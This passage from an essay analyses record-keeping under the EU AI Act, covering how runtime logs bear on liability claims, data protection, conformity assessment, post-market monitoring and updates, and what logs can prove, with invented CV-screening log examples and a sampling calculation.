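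The passenger would still have to prove her injury and that the defect caused it, though the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of such a defect. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. A court must also presume a defect if a product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's recitals apply this to products that lack a legally required logging function, so a manufacturer that leaves out the log to avoid unfavorable evidence still faces a presumption of defect.

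The disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the defendant is normally the manufacturer. If the building's owner holds the log, the passenger needs another rule of national procedure to get it. If the manufacturer lawfully deleted the log after six months, it has no log to disclose, even though the passenger has three years to sue from when she knew about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Whether a court may hold the deletion against the manufacturer will depend largely on national law and on whether the manufacturer knew that someone had been hurt when it deleted the log.

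Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. If a state is late, an injured person can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. National courts must then interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't create a disclosure procedure that national law rules out.

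The directive would do little to help the rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and lost income alone are not grounds for a claim. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

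### The limits set by data protection and trade secrets

A log of CV scores contains personal data about every applicant, and often about recruiters too. The GDPR allows companies to collect only the data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Article 19 of the AI Act gives the provider a legal reason to keep logs for the required period, but anyone who keeps them longer must be able to explain why.

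The fines give companies a reason to delete logs early. Breaking the GDPR's basic principles can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for deleting logs too soon under the AI Act. Because the six-month minimum is clear but "appropriate" and "necessary" are open to argument, a cautious lawyer might well advise the company to delete everything the day after the six months end.

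Removing names from the log solves only part of the problem. Both draft logging standards define de-identification, which means breaking the link between data and the person they describe. A fully anonymous log could still show how many people a system rejected, but nobody could use it to answer a complaint from any of them. The employer could instead give each applicant a reference number with the rejection, store the names separately and let very few people see them. The log would still contain personal data, but keeping it longer would be much easier to justify.

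It is hard to tell from a log that doesn't record ethnicity whether a screener treats ethnic groups differently, but the GDPR gives data on ethnicity special protection. The AI Act allows a company to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, and requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. After that, the only remaining evidence of the bias may be a statistic in a report.

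Data protection law can also give people access to log data about themselves. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a request by a customer and employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S who wanted to know who had looked at his account data. He was entitled to learn from the bank's logs when staff had consulted his data and for what purposes, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Even then, the employees' rights had to be taken into account. On the same reasoning, the French applicant could ask for her own score and the time of the decision while the log entry exists, but not for her rivals' scores.

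Companies sometimes overstate how much trade secrets limit access to logs. An authority that obtains logs under the AI Act must keep them confidential, so a provider can't refuse access just because the logs would reveal something about its model. Courts hearing product liability claims can also restrict who sees sensitive evidence.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what a company can keep secret from a person affected by an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach that result. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the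 data protection authority or a court, which would then decide how much she could see.

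## Where do logs enter the AI Act's conformity assessment?

The AI Act gives runtime logs no formal place in the conformity assessment, but logs can still enter it at several points, most of them after the first sale. Authorities and claimants usually ask for logs after something has gone wrong, much later than the provider carries out its assessment.

| Stage | Record | Status under the Act |
|---|---|---|
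| Technical documentation | Test logs | Required |
| Regulatory sandbox | Exit report by an authority | Optional, but assessors must consider it |
| Real-world testing | Log of the trial | Counts as a test log |
| Assessment of a new version | Runtime logs of the old version | Optional |
| Post-market monitoring | Runtime logs and other data | The provider must analyse relevant data |
| Serious incident | Log entries from around the incident | Useful for the required investigation |
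| Update | Logs from before and after the change | Can show whether a new assessment is due |
| Notified body's later audits | Runtime logs | The body can ask for necessary information |

### What the technical documentation must contain

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to that list.

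The technical documentation required by Annex IV includes the provider's testing methods, data and metrics, along with "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". This wording leaves it unclear whether the logs must be signed as well as the reports. A provider can avoid the question by having the same person sign both.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe how the provider will evaluate the system's performance after sale and to include the post-market monitoring plan, but it does not list runtime logs among the required contents. For the CV screener, the plan might say that an analyst will use the logs each month to calculate how often recruiters overrule a score. Before any log entries exist, the documentation would already explain how the provider will use them.

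Annex IV sets only the minimum contents of the technical documentation, so a provider that already has runtime logs can add them. Findings from the logs should also enter the documentation indirectly, because Annex IV requires a description of the risk management system, and Article 9 requires that system to take account of data from post-market monitoring.

Even the test logs can be hard to complete if the provider has built its product on another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Annex IV and the Act's technical requirements into questions for providers of recruitment software. They warn that such a provider may not get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, either before or after sale. For example, its test log might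 record the version of the screener but not of the language model that produced the scores.

Article 25 requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Union's 2026 regulation added fines for breaking this rule, so a provider now has a better argument for demanding version numbers from its supplier.

### Internal control: the provider checks its own file

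Under Annex VI, the provider of the CV screener verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. The provider also examines the technical documentation to assess whether the screener meets the requirements, then checks that its development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with the documentation.

Runtime logs fit best into the check on monitoring. Before the first sale in January 2028, the provider can confirm only that the arrangements work, for instance that sample entries from an employer's server reach the analyst assigned to read them. If the provider has to repeat the assessment in 2029, it will have a year of real monitoring to examine. For example, if the plan required a monthly review of all rejections that no recruiter had checked, the provider can then see whether anyone did those reviews and what they found.

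Annex VI does not specify how thoroughly the provider must check. A provider that ignored logs that showed problems during a second assessment would probably face no consequences unless an authority later asked for those logs.

The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other areas in Annex III through a delegated act. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. What authorities find in providers' logs over the first few years would be good evidence for that decision.

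### When a notified body does the checking

Three kinds of biometric system in Annex III can require outside assessment by a notified body: those that identify people at a distance, sort people by sensitive characteristics, or infer emotions. The provider may choose internal control instead if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt. So far the Commission has cited only the standard on quality management. Unless more standards or common specifications are available in time, these providers will need outside assessment.

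Providers can normally choose any notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Provider verifies it | Notified body assesses and approves it |
| Technical documentation | Provider examines it | Notified body examines it |
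| Data sets | Provider uses its own | Notified body gets full access where it needs it |
| Tests | Provider relies on its own | Notified body can demand more or run its own |
| Trained model | Provider has whatever access it has built or bought | Notified body gets access only as a last resort |
| After sale | Provider monitors the system | Notified body also audits the provider periodically |
| Certificate | None | Valid for up to four years for Annex III systems |

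Annex VII does not mention runtime logs. It gives the notified body a right of access to training, validation and testing data, which includes a runtime log only if the provider has reused it for one of those purposes. But the notified body can also require "further evidence" while it examines the documentation, and that phrase is broad enough to include logs from a trial or an earlier version of the system.

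The later audits offer a better opportunity to use logs. The provider must share all necessary information, and the notified body can test the system again. For the face-recognition system at a railway station, an auditor could use the log to calculate what share of suggested matches the officers rejected, and compare it with the error rate in the provider's original test report. A large difference would be a good reason to run more tests.

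But the provider may not have that log. Article 72 exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces from post-market monitoring, so the police may never share the entries. The assessor in this example would be a market surveillance authority, which has its own powers to demand data from deployers. A private notified body would have to rely on what the provider could supply.

Annex VII also sets no interval for the audits and does not mention unannounced visits, which is surprising after the PIP breast implant scandal. The certificate's expiry at least forces a reassessment, at which the notified body could ask for several years of monitoring results, but a declaration under internal control has no expiry date.

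### Lifts, toys and medical devices

For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment under the law that governs the product. Article 43(3) already gave assessors the Annex VII powers to see data sets, require tests and, if other checks are not enough, examine the model. The European Union's 2026 regulation added the assessment of the quality management system and the periodic audits.

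Under this change, a notified body that assesses the door-safety software in a lift must return after the lift is in use. That makes the change more important for runtime logs than a technical correction, which is what the regulation's preamble calls it.

Some sector laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the amended article, a manufacturer can use this option for a product with high-risk AI only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include logging, so manufacturers cannot use the option for these products until a cited standard or a common specification covers logging.

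The amended article also addresses a shortage of assessors. A notified body that already assesses lifts can assess the AI in them too, if the authority that designated it has checked that it meets certain AI Act rules on independence and competence. The notified body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

It is not clear what happens after that date. According to the preamble, existing bodies should have this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the AI rules for lifts begin to apply on 2 August 2028. The article sets a deadline for bodies to apply but no end date for the power. Because the article takes precedence over the preamble, a body that applies on time can probably continue while it waits for a decision, but a manufacturer would be wise to ask before booking an assessment for summer 2028.

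A new Annex XIV lists codes that describe what each body is competent to assess. A body that wants to assess camera software in lifts would need one code for lifts (AIP 0104) and another for AI that processes images and video (AIH 0204). A separate code covers systems that learn from their environment. The codes should help manufacturers avoid an assessor that understands lifts but knows little about neural networks.

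The logging rules for these products may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where sector laws already provide equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply in full. It can limit the provisions on logging and on keeping logs, among others.

### How can operating records exist before sale?

If a provider wants its first assessment to include evidence from realistic use, that evidence can come from one of three sources: a regulatory sandbox, a real-world trial, or the logs of an earlier version of the system.

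A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, according to an agreed plan. Each member state must have at least one, either its own or shared with other member states, by 2 August 2027. The authority must answer an application within three months. A CV-screening provider that applied on 2 August might not hear back until early November, a month before the high-risk rules start.

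When the provider leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The provider may use it as evidence of compliance, and notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account". The report is unusual among the evidence in the file because a public authority wrote it. But the provider chooses whether to submit it, so an unfavourable report may never reach a notified body. The report describes the version of the system that the authority saw, so the provider has to account for any later changes.

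Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve certain public interests, such as health care or transport safety. They must delete the data when they leave the sandbox or when the data's retention period ends, and they need to keep logs of the processing only while they take part. The test results stay in the technical documentation, but an assessor may no longer be able to check them against the original data.

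Article 60 allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, which normally has 30 days to respond. In most countries the provider can treat silence as approval. The 2026 regulation extended this option from Annex III systems to products in Section A of Annex I. Member states may set up similar schemes for cars, machinery and other Section B products.

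Suppose the CV-screening provider runs such a trial in 2027 with several employers. Recruiters make their decisions as usual, while the screener scores the same applications in the background. The log entries from the trial belong among the test logs that Annex IV requires.

The trial's safeguards affect what the log contains, because applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time and have their personal data deleted. If the provider asks 8,000 applicants, 5,000 agree and 200 later withdraw, the log may contain only 4,800 of them. People with gaps in their careers might be less willing to take part, and then the log would understate the problem that the provider most needs to find. The provider should report how many applicants it asked, how many agreed and how many withdrew, and compare the people in the log with the employers' usual applicants.

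These trials have more outside supervision than ordinary testing. Authorities can inspect them without warning, and providers must report the final outcome to them. This would make it harder for a provider to run several trials and report only the best one.

The third source of logs is an earlier version of the system. If the provider has sold version 3 since 2025, it may have millions of real log entries when it assesses version 4. Annex IV requires the provider to explain how the new version relates to previous ones, and the old logs would sensibly go in that explanation. They can show which kinds of CV caused problems and how often recruiters overruled the scores.

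They do not show that version 4 handles those cases better. To test this, the provider could run difficult applications from the old log through version 4, if data protection law allows it. This would produce a new test log that is more realistic than one based on invented CVs.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 comes closest to treating runtime logs as conformity evidence. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime so that they can evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and logs are the obvious choice for events that occur thousands of times a day.

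The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026, but the European Union's 2026 regulation made the template voluntary to give providers more flexibility. That is reasonable when providers range from lift makers to recruitment firms, but a binding template could have required every provider to state which log fields it reviews and how often.

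*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticises the Act for not specifying how confident a provider must be that its system still complies, how long a claim of conformity holds, or what failure rate is acceptable. The criticism is mostly right. Although notified-body certificates expire, declarations made under internal control have no similar time limit, and Article 72 contains no numbers.

The missing numbers matter in practice. Suppose that in one month 8,000 applicants without a career gap and 2,000 with one apply through the screener, and that 30% of the first group and 26% of the second reach the shortlist. If the screener treated both groups alike, chance would very rarely produce a difference that large in groups of this size. At a small employer with 400 and 100 applicants, chance would produce a difference of at least four percentage points, in either direction, in about two months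 out of five.

Investigating every such difference will waste a lot of the provider's time, but waiting for certainty may let discrimination go unnoticed for years. The Act leaves this choice to the provider, and a provider that decides only after seeing the logs can always find a reason to wait. Its monitoring plan should therefore state in advance how large a difference, over how many applicants, will trigger an investigation.

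### Incident reports

If a system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it to the market surveillance authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a CV-screening system could therefore qualify, even though nobody is injured.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

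According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim is an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025.

Logs can help a provider decide whether it has an incident to report. If an applicant with a career gap complains of discrimination, that month's log entries may show whether other applicants with career gaps also received low scores. But the provider only summarizes the incident in its report, and Article 73 does not require it to attach the log, so an authority that wants to check the summary must ask for the entries.

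### When does an update require a new assessment?

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes to the system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

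Suppose the provider releases version 5 of the CV screener in January 2029, and this version retrains itself every month on recruiters' latest decisions. The technical documentation describes the retraining and sets two limits. Each new model must agree with a panel of recruiters on at least 89% of a fixed set of test applications. Applicants with a career gap must also reach the shortlist at least 90% as often as other applicants.

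| Month | What happens | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| February | New model scores 91% and 0.96 in tests, with similar results in use | No new assessment, because the provider planned this change |
| March | New model scores 90% and 0.93 in tests, but the runtime logs give 0.87 | Correction, and possibly a new assessment |
| April | Provider switches to a different language model, which it had not planned | New assessment if the change affects compliance |
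| May | Provider adds a function that ranks employees for promotion | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
| June | Nothing in the system changes, but different people apply and accuracy falls | Correction, but probably no new assessment |

The runtime logs matter most in March. The new model would appear to be within its limits from the test log alone. The problem shows up only in the runtime logs, perhaps because the test applications no longer resemble the real ones.

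Whether the March change requires a new assessment depends on what the provider had foreseen. The provider had planned the monthly retraining, but not a ratio of 0.87. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission has not yet said whether unpredictable drift within set bounds counts as "foreseen". A result outside the bounds seems easier to classify as unforeseen. Article 43(4) refers to predetermined changes in performance as well as in the system, so a provider can hardly argue that it planned a result it had promised to avoid.

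June is different because the definition of a substantial modification requires a change to the AI system. If only the applicants have changed, the provider has not modified anything. Even so, the system may no longer meet the accuracy requirement, in which case the provider must correct it. That correction could itself be a substantial modification.

*Conformance as a Distribution* proposes a much simpler rule, that any change to the recorded configuration counts as a substantial modification. The rule would be easy to check from a log of version numbers, but it is far stricter than the Act. The February update would need a new assessment, and providers would have a reason to postpone useful repairs.

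Under internal control, the provider itself decides whether a change is substantial, and has an obvious interest in deciding that it is not. For a system with an Annex VII certificate, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

An authority that doubts the provider's decision will need the logs from before and after the update. By the time it asks for them, the provider may have deleted the February entries. The provider should therefore keep each month's totals in the technical documentation, which it can do without including personal data.

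Retraining gives authorities another way to get the logs. If version 5 is trained on recruiters' decisions in its own log, those entries become training data, which market surveillance authorities can access where they need it for their work.

Automatic retraining can interfere with an incident investigation. The duty to inform the authorities before altering the system covers changes that the provider makes as part of its investigation, so it may not cover a scheduled update. The provider should pause retraining, or at least archive the model that was running at the time of the incident.

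Even planned updates can cause trouble for users. The same CV might score 0.58 in February and 0.49 in March, falling below a cut-off of 0.55. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, use the title phrase for cases where users can't tell why the same input now gives a different output. They argue that the AI Act is too coarse to solve this, because many permitted changes still affect how far users should trust a system. They propose telling users about a change once it crosses a set threshold, so that recruiters hear only about the updates that matter. The log can supply the version numbers and scores for such a notice, but someone still has to work out why the scores changed.

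### What would an assessor check?

The Act gives little detail on how to test each requirement. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, try to fill this gap with 66 checks under 11 headings. They divide the checks into controls, which cover documents, procedures and safeguards, and tests, which cover how the system behaves.

| Heading | Controls | Tests |
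|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Society and environment | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **53** | **13** |

Only robustness and safety has more tests than controls. There may be even less actual measurement than this, because some tests only check whether the provider has done something. The drift test, for instance, confirms that the provider has a way to monitor changes in the data.

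The assessor checks logging only as a control, verifying that the system keeps detailed logs, that someone reviews them and that the provider has a deletion policy. None of these checks uses the log entries to find out whether the system is accurate or fair. The closest is a risk management test that calls for continuous verification and early detection of anomalies after sale.

Some of the framework's references to the Act are wrong or misleading. It places the duty to keep logs in Article 18, which covers documentation, instead of Article 19. For environmental and social well-being it cites Articles 27 and 40, but Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and Article 40 is about standards. Neither requires a provider to track energy use, which is one of the framework's checks. The framework also lists informed consent under human oversight, although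 Article 14 does not require it, and calls for tamper-evident logs, which Article 12 does not mention. These may be good practices, but a provider that does not follow them has not necessarily broken the Act.

Buscemi and colleagues try out the framework on software from the vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. The example shows how an engineer could fill in the list, down to logging each detection and each use of the fallback mode. It is less useful as a model for a conformity assessment under the Act, because most of it does not apply directly to vehicles.

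The logging function seems worth testing as well as checking on paper, since it is one of the easier things to test. An assessor could have the CV screener score an application, overrule the score, disconnect the server for a minute, install a new version, and then look for the log entries that the documentation describes. If the overruled score is missing, the assessor has found a defect that reading the provider's logging policy would not have revealed.

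## What can a log prove, and what can it not?

Even if the CV screener passes that test and its log contains every expected entry, the assessor still has to decide what the entries establish. Some requirements in the AI Act depend on the facts of particular cases, such as whether a recruiter could have stopped a rejection. Others, such as accuracy, depend on how the system behaves across thousands of cases, so no single entry can show whether they are met.

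### When can a record answer a question of fact?

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for when a record can answer yes-or-no questions about what happened in particular events, who had authority at the time and how the events were connected. Under this criterion, the record must contain both the legal category of the events and the relation between them on which the answer depends.

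By definition, a record is enough to answer a question if some procedure would always give the correct answer from the record's contents. So if two situations call for different answers but leave identical records, the record isn't enough to answer the question.

One of Janssen's questions is "was a human able to intervene?" The invented log entry for the applicant who scored 0.41 doesn't show this. Its human review field contains "none", and the same entry could have come from either of two offices. In one, rejection emails wait in a queue for 24 hours, and a recruiter on duty can cancel them. In the other, the system sends the email at once, and only a manager who is on holiday could reverse the decision. A human was able to intervene only in the first office.

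To distinguish the two offices, the log must record who had the authority to reverse the decision and when the decision took effect:

```
time              2028-03-14 09:42:07 UTC
result            not shortlisted
can_reverse       recruiter_118
on_duty_until     2028-03-14 17:00:00 UTC
email_sent        2028-03-15 09:42:07 UTC
human_review      none
```

Recruiter 118 had more than seven hours on duty in which to stop the rejection, which appears to be enough time. The rest of the log may weaken that conclusion. If 900 rejections were waiting for the same recruiter in those hours, the recruiter had about 29 seconds for each. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that a reviewer with too much material and too little time may just rubber-stamp decisions.

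Many logs don't identify the reviewer. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source logging tool, partly to comply with Article 12. Its log recorded which client organisation used the system, but not which person. Adding names would have meant changing how users log in, and might have raised privacy objections. The Act requires names only for remote biometric identification, so a CV-screening provider may leave them out. It would then need other evidence that human oversight works.

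Naming the person responsible isn't enough either. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), written by two employees of the software company JFrog, proposes a signed record for software written by AI. The format requires an accountable owner's name but makes reviewers' names optional, so a record could be complete even if nobody had read the code.

### Did confidential information cross the barrier?

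Janssen's second worked case involves AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions by themselves. One agent at a bank can read confidential documents about a planned takeover. Another can send messages to the bank's traders, who must not learn about the takeover. A log of their morning might contain these invented entries:

```
10:02  agent_A  read   deal_room/project_heron.pdf   permitted
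10:09  agent_A  write  shared/market_summary.txt     permitted
10:15  agent_B  read   shared/market_summary.txt     permitted
10:16  agent_B  send   trading_desk                  permitted
```

Each step is allowed. The log is identical whether the market summary contains yesterday's share prices, which would be harmless, or a hint about the takeover, which would be a serious problem for the bank.

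Answering the question would require labels in the record that mark the deal room as confidential and the trading desk as barred from receiving its information. The record would also have to show whether anything in the message came from the takeover document. Software can track this by tagging data from the deal room and passing the tag on to everything derived from it.

Security researchers also use a stricter definition, under which the barrier holds only if the traders would have received the same message whatever the deal room contained. An ordinary log can't show whether the barrier meets this definition, because it records only a single run. Someone would have to run the agents again with a different takeover document. Similarly, if a CV-screening provider promises to ignore applicants' health, the log may show that a CV mentioned an illness, but to find out whether the mention affected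 the score, the provider has to remove it and score the CV again.

Kaptein and colleagues, of Eindhoven University of Technology and Kyvvu, which develops control software for agents, suggest a cruder safeguard. A shared register records which agents have touched data on one side of the barrier and blocks them from acting on the other. The register is easy to audit, but it records contact with confidential data rather than the movement of information. It would stop an agent that had read the takeover document from sending the traders even a harmless, unrelated message. It could also miss information passed through the shared file unless the tag travelled with the file.

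Even a good tagging system has gaps. Janssen notes that summarising a document can destroy the link to its source, and that a person can read something on one screen and type it into another.

### How useful is the criterion?

The criterion is close to a truism, because nobody can use a record to answer a question if it lacks the information the answer depends on. Janssen acknowledges that it may be trivial if the logs companies already keep contain both elements. It would be most useful as a design exercise, in which a provider could list the questions an authority is likely to ask and check whether any field in the log would differ depending on whether the answer was yes or no.

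An assessor who reads the screener's log together with the staff rota and the settings of the employer's email system may be able to answer a question that none of these records could settle alone. Janssen says that a record without labels or relations can raise a suspicion but can't establish a finding. A suspicion can still matter in law, because in a discrimination case it may help shift the burden of proof to the employer.

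A record that meets the criterion can still be false or incomplete. For example, the recruiter named in the entry may have left the company in January. Janssen therefore presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient.

Janssen has also published a plan for testing the criterion. Three panels of experts in fields such as auditing and data protection would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would get a plain log, another the log plus links between events, and the third the log plus both links and legal labels. Panel members could answer "cannot determine", so that the results would separate ignorance from lucky guesses. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with links and labels, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. Janssen had not recruited the panels when the plan came out in July 2026 and has reported no results. A fourth panel with a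 plain log and the employer's ordinary paperwork would make the test more realistic.

The criterion excludes fairness, robustness, non-discrimination, explainability and transparency, because they are not findings about particular events. So it can't help an assessor decide whether the CV screener is accurate or treats parents fairly.

### Should the log also record what people did?

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further than Janssen on the content of logs. It argues that many serious failures come from the way people and AI systems work together. People may misunderstand who is deciding, for instance, or fail to correct a mistake they have noticed. A log of inputs, outputs and errors misses this, so the paper calls such logs insufficient for high-risk systems that people and AI operate together. It proposes a minimum record with six items:

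| Proposed item | Invented example from CV screening |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The screener passes a rejection to recruiter 118 |
| Declared and observed role | The instructions call the score advice, but recruiters follow it 99% of the time |
| Oversight checkpoints | The recruiter opens the CV for 40 seconds before confirming |
| Repair episodes | The recruiter corrects a misread date, and the system scores the CV again |
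| Grounding signals | The reason for the score refers to a line in the CV |
| Owner of the final decision | Recruiter 118 confirms the rejection |

Comparing a screening tool's declared role with its observed role seems particularly valuable, since an employer can describe the tool as advisory while its staff follow every recommendation. But 99% agreement between staff and the tool could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is paying attention. The employer could tell which by occasionally adding a fictitious application with an obviously wrong score and seeing whether a recruiter catches the error.

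The paper uses a made-up hiring process and a real dispute, Moffatt v. Air Canada, to illustrate its proposal. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The case only partly supports the paper. Moffatt won with a very simple record, a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. It did not show why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or who at the airline was supposed to check its answers. The tribunal could decide the claim without this information, but someone assessing whether the chatbot was fit to stay in service would need it.

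*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a similar gap in the records of AI agents. A log may show that an agent booked a flight without showing whether the traveller saw the final fare or the cancellation terms first. But the paper warns against keeping everything, because detailed logs can expose customers' private data and put workers under surveillance. A record of how long each recruiter looked at each CV would be useful evidence of oversight, but an employer could easily misuse it to rank recruiters by speed. The paper recommends a common record that shows each reader only the parts they need.

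### How much traceability does Article 12 require?

A provider could reply that Article 12 does not require a full reconstruction. It requires traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system" at a level appropriate to the system's purpose, according to the wording reproduced in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A recruiter's hesitation over a CV is not obviously part of how the system functions.

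Mahale (2026) supports this reading in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, despite wanting fuller records. All three purposes of logging in Article 12 concern the system as a whole. A provider can log enough to serve these purposes and still be unable to tell which step led to a disputed decision. The Commission's request for a logging standard adds nothing, since it only asks for specifications covering all the elements of Article 12.

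The reply is persuasive on Article 12, but it doesn't help the provider with Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A provider that leaves recruiters' actions out of the log may comply with Article 12 but have little evidence that anyone can overrule the system in practice. For a CV screener, it would be proportionate to record who confirmed a rejection, when, and whether they changed the result. Recording all six items for every application would probably be too much.

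### Which step caused the result?

Some disputes depend on what happened inside the system. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages: extracting information from the CV, converting it into numbers, scoring it, drawing up a shortlist and making the final decision. Suppose the software misreads "2019–2026" as "2019–2020" in the first stage. The applicant appears to have one year of experience instead of seven, and gets a low score even though the scoring stage works correctly. The log can show where the error arose only if it includes the extracted dates as well as the original CV and the score.

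The cause is harder to find when an agent chooses its own steps, partly at random. An investigator might rerun the process from a given step and see how much the result changes. Mahale shows that this can mislead, using an example of a four-step chain in which only the second and fourth steps affect the result. The second step looks something up, and the fourth acts on it. Rerunning the chain from the irrelevant first step also repeats the lookup with a new random choice, so the first step appears to matter exactly as much as the second.

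The remedy is to change one step while reusing the original random choices in all later steps. The irrelevant steps then correctly have no measured effect. This works only if the log contains enough information to reproduce those choices, which the Act does not require. Even then, a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten of Mahale's example, the lookup has a measured effect of zero because its direct effect and its effect through the fourth step cancel out.

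Mahale tested these methods on artificial examples rather than on a working recruitment or credit system. The tests are still a good reason to be cautious when a provider cites one log line as the cause of a decision.

### How many errors can a clean sample hide?

Accuracy needs a different approach because it concerns a rate rather than an event. Suppose the CV screener rejects 36,000 applicants in a year. The log doesn't show how many of them were suitable, but it does list the rejections, so an assessor can draw 300 at random and ask experienced recruiters to read the CVs. Suppose the recruiters find no wrongful rejections.

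If the screener wrongly rejects a share *p* of these applicants, each CV in the sample has a probability of 1 − *p* of being a sound rejection. With *n* independent cases, the chance of finding no errors at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

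When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same arithmetic gives the failure-free hours that IEC 61508 requires for a proven-in-use argument at 95% confidence.

The recruiters found no errors in the 300 CVs, so the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. Between zero and about 360 of the 36,000 applicants may therefore have been wrongly rejected. The bound means that if 360 rejections were wrong, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about one time in twenty.

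One error in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 570 people. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or 36 people, the recruiters would have to read about 3,000 CVs without finding an error.

The calculation also assumes that the recruiters recognise every wrongful rejection. If they spot only 80% of them, the bound rises to 1.25%, or 450 people. They may spot fewer if they can see the screener's score, so the assessor should hide it and mix in some CVs that the screener accepted. Even with these precautions, the result depends on the recruiters' judgment of which rejections were wrongful.

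An overall figure can hide a problem in one group. Suppose a fifth of the rejected applicants, or 7,200 people, have a career gap, and 60 of them are in the sample. If all 60 cases are clean, the bound for this group is about 5%, which is again 360 people, so the sample can't rule out that all the wrongful rejections are in this group. An assessor worried about career gaps should draw a separate, larger sample of those applicants.

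How the assessor draws the sample matters as much as its size. Suppose the assessor reads 300 rejections by picking ten vacancies and reading 30 from each. A wrong setting could make every rejection for one vacancy wrong without affecting those for other vacancies. The assessor has then checked only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is about 26%. Drawing 300 rejections at random from the whole log avoids this.

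### What happens after an update?

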